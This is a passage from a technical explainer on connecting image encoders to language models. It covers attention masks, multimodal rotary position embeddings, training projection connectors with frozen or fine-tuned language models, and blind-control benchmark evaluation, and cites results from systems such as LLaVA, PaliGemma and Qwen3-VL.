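The gradient approaches zero as the probabilities of the correct tokens approach 1, no matter how much of the image the answer leaves out. If the answer is "two dogs", this example does not train $W$ to make the colour of a collar usable. The gradient is also small when the model can confidently predict the correct answer from the question alone. The projection may still preserve the unused detail, because a matrix with linearly independent columns loses no information, but the loss does not train it to do so.

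The formula also shows why PaliGemma can start with all its projection weights at zero. Every image token is the same vector at first, but the gradient depends on the patch features $z_j$, which are not zero, so the first update can already make the tokens differ.

### Which positions can attend to which

A second mask, inside the attention layers, determines which positions each position can attend to. Before the softmax that produces the attention weights, the model sets the scores of forbidden pairs to $-\infty$, which makes their weights zero. Decoder-only language models use a causal mask, under which position $i$ can attend to position $j$ only if $j \le i$. Training on text requires this mask, because otherwise the model could copy the next token instead of predicting it.

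A causal mask prevents image tokens from attending to later image tokens, even though this would leak nothing, since image tokens are never targets. The image tokens enter row by row from the top left, so the first can't attend to any other image token, while the last can attend to all of them. If the question follows the image, no image token can attend to the question. The layers then process the image tokens in the same way whatever the question is, and the relevant information has to be extracted at the question and answer positions.

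PaliGemma uses a prefix mask, which allows two-way attention throughout the image and the question and causal attention in the answer. If the image and question together occupy the first $P$ positions, position $i$ can attend to position $j$ whenever $j \le \max(i, P)$. Wu, Kim and Akata (2026), in *From Drop-off to Recovery*, tested a more limited change, with two-way attention among image tokens only. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) proposes the same change. In the 271-position example, the three masks give these numbers of available positions:

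| Position | Causal mask | Two-way among image tokens | Prefix mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image token | 1 | 256 | 268 |
| Last image token | 256 | 256 | 268 |
| First question token | 257 | 257 | 268 |
| First answer token | 269 | 269 | 269 |

Beyer and colleagues compared the prefix mask with two alternatives, one that applied causal masking to the question and one that applied it to both the image and the question. Both worked, but clearly less well than the prefix mask. They attribute the benefit to the fact that image tokens can take the question into account from the start. Because they trained all of PaliGemma's weights in this experiment, the language model could adapt to a mask it had not used in text pretraining. A frozen language model cannot adapt this way, and Lee and colleagues tested the mask and the placement of the image for that case.

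A prefix mask also has two drawbacks. Question tokens can attend to later question tokens, so they cannot serve as prediction targets, and the loss has to leave them out. Image tokens can attend to the question, so the model has to process the image again for each new question. If the image comes first and the mask is causal, the model can store the image's keys and values and reuse them.

Wu and colleagues' results suggest that two-way attention among image tokens alone has a smaller effect. They trained six LLaVA-1.5-style models, one for each combination of three encoders and two masks. They then fitted linear classifiers that used each patch's vector inside the language model to predict what the patch shows. With CLIP as the encoder, the two-way mask raised accuracy for the first patch by 14.35 percentage points, but the advantage shrank over the following patches. Switching from the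 causal to the two-way mask raised the best segmentation score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, by only 0.42 points with CLIP and 0.32 with the image-only encoder DINOv2, but with SigLIP the score rose from 35.39 to 41.26.

Their question-answering results were mixed. With SigLIP, the TextVQA score rose from 50.2 to 53.6, but the score on VizWiz, which uses photographs taken by blind people, fell from 58.2 to 53.3. With CLIP, most scores barely changed. One model per setting is too few to distinguish effects of a few points from chance, but the causal mask does not seem to be a serious handicap except for the first few patches.

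Another way to give image tokens access to text is to put the text first. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports that when an object's name came before its image, the vectors at the image positions of LLaVA-OneVision 7B worked better for matching corresponding parts of objects across images. The content of the text mattered, because in a related test a false description of the scene, such as "daytime" for a photograph taken at night, gave worse results than random text.

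### Numbering the positions of a two-dimensional image

Apart from the mask, attention does not depend on the order of its inputs, so a language model needs position information from elsewhere. Most current models use rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions. RoPE divides a query into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as a point in a plane. At position $p$, it rotates pair $\ell$ by the angle $\theta_\ell\, p$, where the frequency $\theta_\ell$ falls from pair to pair. The key gets the same treatment. If $R(p)$ stands for all these rotations together, the attention score between a query $q$ at position $p_1$ and a key $k$ at position $p_2$ is, up to a scale factor,

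$$\big(R(p_1)q\big)^\top \big(R(p_2)k\big) = q^\top R(p_2 - p_1)\,k.$$

The two rotations combine into one that depends only on the distance between the positions. High-frequency rotations distinguish neighbouring positions, while low-frequency rotations change slowly enough to represent long distances.

LLaVA numbers its image tokens in sequence, like words, going row by row. In a 24 by 24 grid of patches, horizontal neighbours are one position apart and vertical neighbours are 24 positions apart. The last patch of a row is also one position from the first patch of the next, although they lie on opposite sides of the image. *Decoupled Vision-Language System for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (2026) criticises this numbering for discarding the image's spatial structure. Some spatial information remains, however, because the encoder has already added position information to the patch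 features.

Alibaba's Qwen2-VL introduced multimodal RoPE, or M-RoPE, which gives every token three coordinates, for time, height and width. Each pair of dimensions that RoPE rotates uses one of the three. Wang and colleagues give a text token the same number in all three coordinates, which makes the method equivalent to ordinary RoPE for text. All tokens of an image share one time coordinate, and their height and width coordinates follow the grid. Text after the image starts at one more than the highest coordinate so far.

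If the 256 image tokens in the earlier example form a 16-by-16 grid and numbering starts at 0, they all have time coordinate 0, and their height and width coordinates run from 0 to 15. The question then occupies positions 16 to 27 and the answer 28 to 30, whereas LLaVA's numbering would put the answer at 268 to 270. M-RoPE also keeps position numbers small, which Wang and colleagues say helps the model handle longer sequences than it was trained on.

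Qwen2-VL assigned each coordinate a separate block of frequencies, so no coordinate had the full range from high to low. The Qwen team found that this made long videos harder for the model to understand. In Qwen3-VL, the coordinates alternate across the frequencies. *Revisiting Multimodal Positional Encoding in Vision–Language Models* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced this scheme. It recommends laying out positions unambiguously, giving every coordinate the full frequency range, and keeping text positions as they were in the pretrained language model. Qwen3-VL also stopped encoding the absolute time of video frames in the position numbers, which became very large and sparse in long videos. Instead, it writes the time in seconds as text before each group of frames.

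How much do these coordinates matter? Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Multimodal Rotary Positional Embedding in Vision-Language Models*, separated two effects: the coordinates affect attention between image tokens, and they also affect attention between text and image tokens. One cannot remove only the second effect by choosing different coordinates. For a text token $x$ and image tokens $a$ and $b$,

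$$R(p_b - p_a) = R(p_a - p_x)^\top R(p_b - p_x).$$

If $a$ and $b$ have the same rotation relative to every text token, the right-hand side is the identity, and the position difference between $a$ and $b$ also disappears. The method therefore gives each image token two sets of coordinates, one for each kind of attention.

The first experiment changed the position coordinates in trained Qwen3-VL models without retraining them. The models then had to draw a box around an object described in words. Giving all image tokens the same height and width coordinates in attention between image tokens reduced the 2B model's accuracy from 82.4% to 18.5% and the 8B model's from 86.1% to 5.3%. Doing this only in attention between text and image tokens had almost no effect on accuracy.

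The large drop shows that the finished models rely on the coordinates, but models trained without them do nearly as well. New 2B models reached 82.5% accuracy when trained with the original coordinates and 82.2% when trained without positions among image tokens. The difference was larger for the 4B model under a stricter standard for the box, at 28.0% with the coordinates and 23.9% without. Presumably a model trained without these coordinates learns to use the position information from the encoder and the order that the causal mask imposes. Removing the spatial offsets between text and image raised the strict score by 1.2 points in both model sizes.

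RoPE can also weaken attention to the image as a conversation grows, because each new word is further from the image and the maximum possible attention score tends to fall with distance. In *Beyond Sequential Distance*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured declining attention to the image as they put more text between it and the question. Part of the decline comes from competition with more tokens. To remove the part due to distance, they calculate attention from text to the image as if every token in a stretch of text were at that stretch's first position. Attention within the text and within the image still uses the normal distances. Average accuracy rose by 4.10% with long contexts and did not fall with short ones.

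### Models that predict images too

Models with discrete image codes, such as Chameleon and Emu3, give each code an entry in the vocabulary, so the softmax can assign a probability to the next image code just as it does to the next text token. By the chain rule, the product of these probabilities over the whole sequence defines a joint distribution over image codes and text. The model can generate an image by choosing codes one at a time, and a separate decoder then turns them into pixels.

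If the 256 image positions in the example held codes and counted as targets, they would far outnumber the three answer tokens in the loss. A model that guessed uniformly among 32,768 codes would have a loss of $\ln 32{,}768 \approx 10.4$ at each image position, or about 2,662 in total, compared with 1.02 for the three answer tokens. Training would therefore reward the model for learning what images look like, including details that no caption mentions.

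The probability applies to the codes, though, not to the image itself. Replacing a feature with the nearest stored vector discards whatever distinguishes it from other features with the same code. A linear projection avoids discarding this information because its outputs can vary continuously, but for the same reason the softmax, which covers a finite set of tokens, cannot assign them probabilities.

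A model can also take continuous image inputs and produce discrete visual outputs. PaliGemma receives image features through a linear projection, but its vocabulary includes 1,024 extra tokens for locations in an image and 128 for the shapes of objects. It can therefore answer with a box or an outline, and it can learn to do so from the usual loss on the answer. These tokens describe the parts of the image relevant to a question, and the model still assigns no probability to the input image.

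## Training the projection while the language model stays frozen

Training only the connector can let a text-only language model use images without changing the model's weights. Errors in the predicted text pass back through the frozen layers to the connector, which is the only part the optimiser updates. This takes less compute than training the language model as well, and it leaves the model's behaviour on text alone unchanged. But because the language model can't adapt to image inputs, the connector has to turn image features into inputs the frozen model can already use.

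### Freezing the language model or fine-tuning it

In 2021, Tsimpoukelli and colleagues compared freezing the language model with updating it. For their system Frozen, they trained an image encoder and a linear map in front of a frozen language model with 7 billion parameters, using about three million image-caption pairs from the public Conceptual Captions dataset. They stopped training when the loss on held-out captions stopped improving, usually after about one pass through the data. In another version, they also updated the language model, starting from its pretrained weights.

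Both versions were tested on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs that neither had trained on. A blind control, which answers the same questions without the images, shows how much the images contributed. It was trained like Frozen but with every image blacked out, so its encoder could learn only a fixed soft prompt. The table gives accuracy in per cent with zero, one or four worked examples in the prompt.

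| Version | No examples | One example | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen language model | 29.5 | 35.7 | 38.2 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 24.0 | 28.2 | 29.2 |
| Frozen language model, black images | 26.2 | 33.5 | 33.3 |

The frozen language model outscored the fine-tuned one by 5.5 points without examples and by 9 points with four. The fine-tuned model did worse than the blind control even though it had the images. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues explain that because there is far less captioned image data than text, fine-tuning on captions harms the general abilities the model learned from text. Their result applies to fine-tuning on captions, and training on questions and answers could turn out differently.

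Frozen used its images, but not very well. Without examples, the images added only 3.3 points. When the training data also included VQAv2 questions, Frozen reached 48.4%, compared with 39.1% for a blind version. Oscar, a specialised system of the time, reached 73.8%.

A larger language model helped. On OK-VQA, whose questions require outside knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 12.6% with four examples, compared with 6.6% for a 400-million-parameter model.

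### Training nothing but a matrix

Frozen trained its image encoder from scratch, so the encoder's features could adapt to the language model. In LiMBeR, Merullo and colleagues froze a pretrained image encoder as well as the language model, and trained only a single linear layer. They used three million image-caption pairs for 15,000 steps, with a batch size of 2,048, or about ten passes through the data. Training took about 1.75 days on 16 GPUs.

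They compared encoders trained with different amounts of language. CLIP learned from captions, NF-ResNet-50 learned to sort images into named categories, and BEIT learned to fill in hidden parts of images without labels or text. The baseline was an NF-ResNet-50 with random weights. The table's caption score, CIDEr-D, compares a caption's words with those of human captions and gives informative words more weight. The last column gives the share of captions that named the right animal in a separate set of animal photographs.

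| Encoder | COCO captions (CIDEr-D) | VQA2, no examples (%) | VQA2, four examples (%) | Right animal named (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.9 | 33.3 | 40.3 | 59 |
| NF-ResNet-50 | 36.2 | 27.6 | 39.2 | 43 |
| BEIT | 22.3 | 24.9 | 31.7 | 13 |
| NF-ResNet-50, random weights | 4.8 | 25.3 | 37.4 | 0.4 |
| No image | – | 20.6 | 37.0 | – |

A single linear projection of CLIP features was enough for GPT-J to write recognisable captions. The comparison between encoders is not perfectly controlled, because CLIP supplied 144 image tokens, BEIT 196 and NF-ResNet-50 two.

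Without examples, CLIP scored 12.7 points higher on question answering than the language model with no image. The random encoder, which had learned nothing about images, also scored 4.7 points higher than the language model alone, so part of CLIP's gain probably comes from the soft-prompt effect of having any trained vectors in the input. CLIP's advantage over the random encoder was 8 points.

BEIT's captions were far better than the random encoder's, but with four examples it answered questions less accurately than the model with no image. Merullo and colleagues found that its captions were often vague, or named something related to what the image showed. They studied this further using the animal photographs, because that dataset lists 85 properties, such as stripes or claws, for its 50 kinds of animal. For each kind, they identified the wrong animal that the captions named most often.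 With BEIT, this animal shared 62% of its properties with the right one on average, compared with 59% for CLIP and 68% for NF-ResNet-50. BEIT's features also grouped animals by traits such as habitat and flippers. Merullo and colleagues conclude that BEIT passes on visual properties about as well as the others but doesn't pass on exact categories.

They also used WordNet, a taxonomy of word meanings, to measure how similar the wrong answers were to the right ones, but this evidence is weaker. BEIT's wrong animals averaged 0.80, where 1 is identical. A baseline labelled "random" scored between 0.7 and 0.8 for most animals, probably because all 50 are mammals.

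BEIT's features, rather than the matrix, seem to have limited its results. A linear projection can only pass on distinctions that the encoder has already made, and linear classifiers trained directly on the encoders' features also distinguished fine categories less well with BEIT. When Merullo and colleagues used a version of BEIT further trained on image classification, the caption score rose from 22.3 to 51.0 with a matrix of the same size.

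They also trained a version of MAGMA, an earlier system that updates the CLIP encoder and small modules added inside GPT-J. Training these extra parts brought no consistent benefit. Their MAGMA version scored 47.5 on COCO captions, below the 54.9 for training the matrix alone, and 41.5% on VQA2 with four examples, slightly above the matrix's 40.3%.

*Projector Is All You Train* (Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff, 2026) reports a similar result for three-dimensional point clouds. The study connected a point-cloud encoder to three language models through a three-layer MLP, and trained either the MLP alone or the MLP together with LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to a language model's weights. Each run had 16 hours on one GPU. Models with only the MLP trained generally classified objects at least as well as those with adapters, partly because training covered about twice as many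 examples in that time. After the same number of examples, they did better on one test and worse on another. Each point cloud represented a single object, and the encoder had learned from text as well as shapes, so the task may suit a frozen language model unusually well.

### A recipe, and how much data it needs

LLaVA's first training stage is a simple recipe for a linear projection. Liu and colleagues proceeded as follows:

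1. They filtered Conceptual Captions down to 595,000 pairs, which still covered a wide range of concepts.
2. They turned each pair into a one-turn conversation. The user's turn was the image and a randomly chosen request to describe it briefly, and the answer was the original caption.
3. They froze CLIP and Vicuna and trained only the matrix, with the loss on the caption.
4. They made one pass through the data with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.002. That is about 4,650 updates, at a learning rate 100 times higher than in the second stage, when they trained Vicuna too.

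LLaVA trained only this way could caption images but was a poor assistant. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 compare its answers to 90 questions with reference answers that a text-only GPT-4 wrote from descriptions of the images. LLaVA earned 21.5% of the reference answers' score without the second stage and 85.1% with it. The matrix was trained only on short captions, so it probably produces image tokens that prompt the model to write short captions, whatever the user asks. A lack of ability is a less likely explanation, because Vicuna could already follow instructions.

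The first stage still helped the second. Without it, accuracy on ScienceQA fell from 90.92% to 85.81%.

A much smaller first stage might have done as well. In *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026) trained MLP connectors on different fractions of LLaVA-1.5's 558,000 caption pairs, then ran the same second stage each time. Between 10 and 20% of the pairs gave most of the benefit on 16 benchmarks, and the scores levelled off at 30 to 40%. The second stage also trained the language model, however, and a connector may need more first-stage training if the language model stays frozen throughout.

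Many different connectors seem to work equally well. Gröger and colleagues trained two connectors from the same starting weights on different datasets, and averaging their weights produced a connector that did slightly better overall than either original. But when they trained two connectors on the same data from different random starting weights, averaging lowered the caption score from about 80 to 0.7. A likely reason is that an MLP's hidden units can end up in any order, so the average mixes units that do unrelated things. A single matrix has no hidden units, so it might not have this problem.

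### Better starting values

If a connector for the same encoder already exists, a developer can convert it instead of starting from random weights. Lee and colleagues did this with the connector between Kimi K2.6's encoder and language model. That connector outputs vectors in Kimi's embedding space, so they looked for a map from that space to the new language model's embedding space.

The two models' vocabularies overlap. For each shared token $k$, let $a_k$ be its embedding in Kimi and $u_k$ its embedding in the new model. The least-squares fit finds the matrix $M$ and vector $c$ that minimise

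$$\sum_k \lVert M a_k + c - u_k \rVert^2 .$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives $c = \bar u - M\bar a$, where the bars stand for averages over the shared tokens. With this value of $c$, the quantity to minimise becomes

$$\sum_k \lVert M (a_k-\bar a) - (u_k-\bar u) \rVert^2 .$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $M$ to zero then gives

$$M = \Big[\sum_k (u_k-\bar u)(a_k-\bar a)^\top\Big]\Big[\sum_k (a_k-\bar a)(a_k-\bar a)^\top\Big]^{-1}.$$

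This takes minutes on one GPU and requires no images. The old connector ends in a linear layer, so one can write it as $W_2\,g(z)+b_2$, where $g$ stands for all its earlier layers. Applying the fitted map to its output gives

$$M\big(W_2\,g(z)+b_2\big)+c = (MW_2)\,g(z) + (Mb_2+c).$$

The new connector therefore has the same form as the old one, with $MW_2$ and $Mb_2+c$ as the weights and bias of its last layer. The formula also applies to a purely linear projection, where $g(z)=z$.

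The fit is poor because the Kimi and Qwen3 embedding spaces are very different. The fit also uses only word embeddings, and image tokens usually lie far from those. Lee and colleagues describe the result as a coarse orientation that training then refines. Their ablations vary other parts of the recipe, so it is hard to say how much training the conversion saves.

Gröger and colleagues' method, PORTAL, does not need an existing connector. It takes the encoder's features for about 1,000 unlabelled images and the language model's embedding table, and finds the 512 directions in which each set of vectors varies most. The projection sends the image features' most variable direction to the embeddings' most variable direction, the second to the second, and so on, and rescales each one:

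$$W = V_t\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma_t/\sigma_s)\,V_s^\top, \qquad b = \mu_t - W\mu_s.$$

The columns of $V_s$ and $V_t$ are the directions for the image features and the embeddings, $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_t$ are the standard deviations along them, and $\mu_s$ and $\mu_t$ are the means. The calculation takes less than 30 seconds on one GPU.

After the usual second stage, a LLaVA-1.5 model with this start averaged 47.4 on the 16 benchmarks, compared with 48.0 with ordinary caption training and 44.9 with a random start. With a single linear layer and a 1-billion-parameter language model, PORTAL scored 44.7, compared with 39.9 for caption training and 37.6 for a random start.

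This is surprising, because nothing in the calculation links pictures to words. The direction that separates dogs from cats could map to any direction in the embedding space. The first stage therefore seems to prepare for training the language model mainly by giving image tokens a suitable average and spread. The language model can then learn what the tokens mean in the second stage. A frozen language model can't learn this, so its connector still has to train on images paired with text.

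### Connecting a 743-billion-parameter language model

For several years, systems with a frozen language model did poorly on difficult tests, and many researchers blamed the connector's small capacity. Lee and colleagues tried the approach again with much larger language models, training connectors of about 50 million weights for GLM-5.2, NVIDIA's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron-3-Ultra, and four Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. All their connectors are MLPs, so the results concern small connectors in general, not linear ones specifically.

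The training data were 131,072 conversations about images from 13 public sources. Kimi K3 wrote the questions and answers. For the Qwen3 models, Lee and colleagues made two passes through the data in 2,048 steps, with a learning rate of 0.0003.

In every Qwen3 run, the loss fell quickly at first, stayed nearly flat for hundreds of steps and then dropped sharply, from 0.75 to 0.50 within 27 steps for the 14-billion-parameter model. The 32-billion-parameter model left the plateau at around step 1,100, compared with step 700 for the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. The loss for GLM-5.2 and Nemotron fell smoothly, but Lee and colleagues trained those connectors with a different setup.

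The connector was already passing on useful information during the plateau. On 16 test examples, the loss was between 0.84 and 0.91 with the image and 4.01 without it. Lee and colleagues suggest that the connector had not yet put this information into a form that the frozen language model could use well.

**Attention mask and image position.** Lee and colleagues used the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to test whether two-way attention among image tokens helps or harms when the language model is frozen. They also compared placing the image inside the user's message with placing it at the start of the sequence. The last three columns give accuracy in per cent on MMMU (university-level questions from 30 subjects), MMMU-Pro (a harder version of MMMU) and BLINK (a test of visual perception).

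| Mask and position | Step at which the loss drops | MMMU | MMMU-Pro | BLINK, single-image tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, in the message | 647 | 55.3 | 33.2 | 49.7 |
| Two-way, in the message | 765 | 53.4 | 33.6 | 48.6 |
| Two-way, at the start | 895 | 51.8 | 32.8 | 48.8 |
| Causal, at the start | 1,230 | 54.0 | 32.5 | 48.3 |

All four connectors reached about the same level. The ordinary arrangement, with a causal mask and the image in the message, left the plateau first. With only one run per setting, even the order of the drops could be due to chance, but these results give no reason to change the mask when the language model is frozen.

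**Suppressed reasoning.** The Qwen3 models can write out their reasoning in a separate block before they answer. This block was always empty in the training conversations, so the connector learned to produce image tokens that led straight to an answer. After training, the 4-billion-parameter model wrote out its reasoning in only 19% of its responses on MMMU-Pro, even with reasoning mode switched on. The language model was frozen, so the image tokens must have caused this. It looks like a version of the problem LLaVA had after its first stage, where the connector learns the style of the training answers along with the content of the images.

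Lee and colleagues repaired this with reinforcement learning, again updating only the connector. They turned 16,384 competition mathematics problems into images, so that the model had to read the image to know the problem. In each update, the model wrote eight responses to each of 64 problems. A response earned 0.25 for the correct format, 0.25 for containing some reasoning and 0.5 for the right answer. One that ran past the length limit usually earned nothing. The method then compares each reward $R_i$ with the others for the same problem:

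$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Suppose all eight responses contain reasoning in the correct format, but only two are right. The rewards are then 1 for two responses and 0.5 for six, with mean 0.625 and standard deviation 0.217. The right responses get $\hat A = 1.73$ and the wrong ones $-0.58$. Training changes the connector to make the first kind more probable and the second less so.

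| Qwen3 model | Responses with reasoning before RL | MMMU-Pro before RL | MMMU-Pro after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 19% | 26.5 | 31.9 |
| 8 billion | 26% | 35.6 | 41.3 |
| 14 billion | 81% | 44.5 | 45.3 |
| 32 billion | 62% | 44.4 | 43.4 |

Reinforcement learning restored reasoning in all four models. It raised the scores of the two smaller models by more than five points, while the changes for the larger ones were within the margin of error. The larger models had mostly returned to reasoning once prompted to.

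After the full procedure, accuracy on MMMU-Pro rose with language model size among the Qwen3 models up to 14 billion parameters, then levelled off. The two largest models, GLM-5.2 and Nemotron, scored 56.8% and 56.9%, more than ten points above the best Qwen3 model. Size may not explain the whole difference, because these two models had different training setups and could write up to 131,072 tokens per answer, while the Qwen3 models were limited to 6,144. Scores on BLINK's single-image tasks rose less within the Qwen3 family, from 44.4% to 52.6%.

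### Measuring what the image adds

GLM-5.2 scored 71.4% on MMMU with its new connector, and 63.6% on the same questions without the images. Most of its lead over two earlier systems with frozen language models, BLIP-2 (34.0%) and MiniGPT-4 (27.6%), therefore probably doesn't come from better vision.

Many questions in visual benchmarks don't require the image. *MMGist* (2026) reports that models given only the text correctly answered 51.2% of the questions in MMMU and 66.7% of those in AI2D, a test about diagrams. It explains that sometimes the wording of the question or the options leaves only one plausible answer, and sometimes general knowledge is enough. A better language model will therefore score higher on such a test even if its connector passes on no image information.

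Lee and colleagues separated the two effects with a blind control, running the same models on the same questions without the images. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Guessing | GLM-5.2, blind | GLM-5.2, with images | Nemotron, blind | Nemotron, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 26.4 | 63.6 | 71.4 | 60.9 | 67.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | 12.2 | 42.3 | 56.8 | 39.7 | 56.9 |
| BLINK, single-image tasks | 41.9 | 41.7 | 50.9 | 41.2 | 56.6 |
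| BLINK, multi-image tasks | 37.1 | 37.8 | 39.6 | 38.1 | 46.9 |

On MMMU-Pro, adding the images raised GLM-5.2's score from 42.3% to 56.8%, a gain of 14.5 percentage points, or about 250 more correct answers out of 1,730. This cut the model's errors by a quarter, so the connector clearly works. But even without images, the model scored 30.1 points above guessing, which is two thirds of its advantage with images, so the headline score reflects the language model more than the connector.

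The gain depends heavily on the task. Images raised GLM-5.2's accuracy by 24.4 points on BLINK's questions about spatial relations and by 20.2 on relative depth, but by only 4.1 on locating objects. Accuracy fell by 14.1 points on judging which of two surfaces is darker. On MMMU, images raised accuracy in accounting from 36.7% to 56.7%, presumably because the numbers needed for the calculation were in the image. In art, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 56.7%.

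GLM-5.2 gained almost nothing on tasks that require comparing several images. All its training conversations had one image each, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the ability to compare images does not emerge from such data. In addition, 44.5% of the responses contained no readable answer, and the scoring replaced these with random guesses. This explains only part of the failure, because if the guesses were right 37.1% of the time, the readable answers must have been right about 42% of the time, which is still close to chance.

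Further training can improve some of these abilities. Lee and colleagues trained the GLM-5.2 connector on 1,000 examples of one task at a time, combining the images for each question into one picture. Accuracy at finding the same point in two photographs rose from 26.2% to 56.4%, but accuracy at counting rose only from 40.0% to 45.8%. Most scores on the other tasks rose slightly. At least some of the weakness therefore came from the training data, and a connector of this size could perform better.

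Researchers also have to choose what replaces the image in a blind control. If the language model stays frozen, removing the image tokens gives back the original language model, which is a natural reference point. After fine-tuning, removing them no longer gives back the original model. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) reports that LLaVA, the model from *Visual Instruction Tuning*, answers text-only questions less accurately than Vicuna, the language model it started from. Using LLaVA's own blind score as the baseline can therefore understate what a language model could do with the text and overstate what the image adds. A control with black images, like the one for Frozen, keeps any benefit from the soft prompt, so it better isolates the effect of the image's content.

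Another option is to choose questions whose answers are hard to guess. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) presents a benchmark on which six open models score only 1 to 9% without the image.

Even a large gain over the blind score does not show that a model uses the relevant detail. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on POPE, which asks whether a given object is in a picture. LLaVA-1.5 answered 94% of questions correctly with the full image and 50%, the rate expected from guessing, with no image. With three quarters of the image blacked out, it still answered 76% correctly. When Lan and colleagues replaced the object it was asked about with an unrelated one, the model said the original object was there 63% of the time. It seems to have inferred the answer from the rest of the scene.

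### Signs that training has failed

A flat loss is the earliest warning of a problem, but it can also be a temporary plateau like those in the Qwen3 runs, one of which lasted more than a thousand steps. Removing the image from a few examples helps to tell the two apart. If the loss hardly changes, the connector is contributing almost nothing, but if it rises a lot, more training may be worthwhile. Swapping in the wrong image would be a stricter test, because the image tokens would still convey the expected style of answer and only the content would be wrong.

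Another sign is fluent captions that have nothing to do with the image. The frozen language model writes good sentences whatever the connector gives it, so fluency isn't evidence that the connector works. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues needed about five attempts for each of their published examples, because Frozen would often repeat the prompt or write something unrelated to the picture. Partial failures are harder to notice. Merullo and colleagues warn that a model which recognises a beach may also mention someone building a sandcastle, because the two often occur together in text. If the picture happens to contain a sandcastle, the caption makes the connector look better than it is.

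The clearest sign is a benchmark score no higher than the blind score, as with BEIT on VQA2. Results by question type are still worth checking before giving up on a connector, since gains and losses can cancel out. With four examples, LiMBeR's CLIP version raised accuracy on questions beginning "what animal is" from 10.2% to 63.6%, and on "what room is" from 15% to 65.9%. On "how many" questions, which are much more common in the test, accuracy fell from 33.6% to 23.3%. The average gain over all questions was only 3.4 points.

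## Training the language model as well: what improves and what is put at risk

While the language model is frozen, the connector has to produce vectors that the existing weights can use. Most developers therefore add a second training stage, which can keep the same input and loss but also updates the language model's layers. These layers process both image tokens and text, so a change that helps with images can harm the model's behaviour on text.

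### LLaVA's second stage

Liu and colleagues left CLIP frozen, kept training the projection matrix and began training all of Vicuna's weights. They made three passes through 158,000 examples, or about 14,800 updates, with a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 0.00002.

Captions alone would not have taught the model to answer questions, and few image datasets with instructions existed in 2023, so Liu and colleagues used a text-only GPT-4 to write one. They gave it captions and object positions for photographs, and it produced 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 questions that require reasoning. GPT-4 was not given the photographs themselves, so any detail it added beyond the captions and positions was a guess.

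They trained on different subsets of the data to find out which kinds mattered. The scores are again percentages of the score the GPT-4 judge gave the reference answers.

| Second-stage data | Examples | Conversation questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 158,000 | 83.1 | 85.1 |
| Descriptions and reasoning | 100,000 | 81.5 | 81.9 |
| Conversations, 5% of descriptions, 10% of reasoning | about 67,000 | 81.0 | 80.5 |
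| Conversations only | 58,000 | 76.5 | 73.8 |
| None | 0 | 22.0 | 21.5 |

Adding about 9,000 examples of the other two kinds to the conversations raised the overall score by 6.7 points. It even helped on conversation questions, so variety seems to matter more than quantity. The test has only 90 questions, though, so differences of two or three points may not mean much.

The jump from 21.5 to 85.1 also overstates how much the model learned about images. In *Vision-Flan*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained a LLaVA-type model on 187 tasks from academic datasets, whose answers are mostly short. The model scored 38.5 on a similar test judged by GPT-4. Further training on just 1,000 of LLaVA's GPT-4-written examples raised this to 78.3, while its score on the multiple-choice test MMBench fell from 69.8 to 67.6. Those examples evidently taught the model to write the kind of answer GPT-4 rates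 highly.

For ScienceQA, Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA separately on the benchmark's questions, for 12 passes. The best version, which used a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, had 90.92% accuracy, and a 7-billion-parameter version had 89.84%. Accuracy was 89.77% when the model gave its answer before its reasoning. Putting the reasoning first mainly saved training time, since the model reached 89.77% in six passes instead of 12. All these differences are much smaller than the five-point loss from skipping the first stage. However, ScienceQA is a limited test of vision. Text-only GPT-4 answered 82.69% of all the questions correctly. On the questions that come with an image, it scored 70.75%, compared with 88.00% for LLaVA.

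### PaliGemma: nothing frozen

Beyer and colleagues trained PaliGemma's encoder, projection and language model together from the start. The main stage used one billion examples, roughly a thousand times as many as LLaVA's two stages combined, at a resolution of 224 pixels. It took just under three days on 256 of Google's TPU chips. Two shorter stages followed, with 50 million examples at 448 pixels and 10 million at 896.

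The reason given for training the encoder was that contrastive pretraining leaves it weak on positions and relations, which captioning and similar tasks can teach. However, gradients early in training can damage an encoder that already works well.

To reach the encoder, the gradient $g_j$ at an image token has to pass back through the projection $h_j = Wz_j + b$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j} = W^\top g_j.$$

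If $W$ is initialized randomly, this vector is a poor guide for two reasons. The language model cannot yet extract usable meaning from the image tokens, so $g_j$ mostly describes how to make them less disruptive. Multiplying by $W^\top$ then turns $g_j$ into an arbitrary direction in the encoder's feature space.

The small matrix from the earlier example, whose first row is $(1, 0, 2)$, illustrates the second problem. Suppose the loss would fall if the first entry of the image token were lower, so that $g = (1,0,0,0)$. Then $W^\top g = (1,0,2)$, and a gradient step lowers the first and third features. If the random first row had been $(-1,3,0)$, the same $g$ would have raised the first feature and lowered the second. Neither change depends on what the features represent. The encoder would be adapting to a matrix that is about to change, and could lose distinctions it learned from 40 billion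 image-text pairs.

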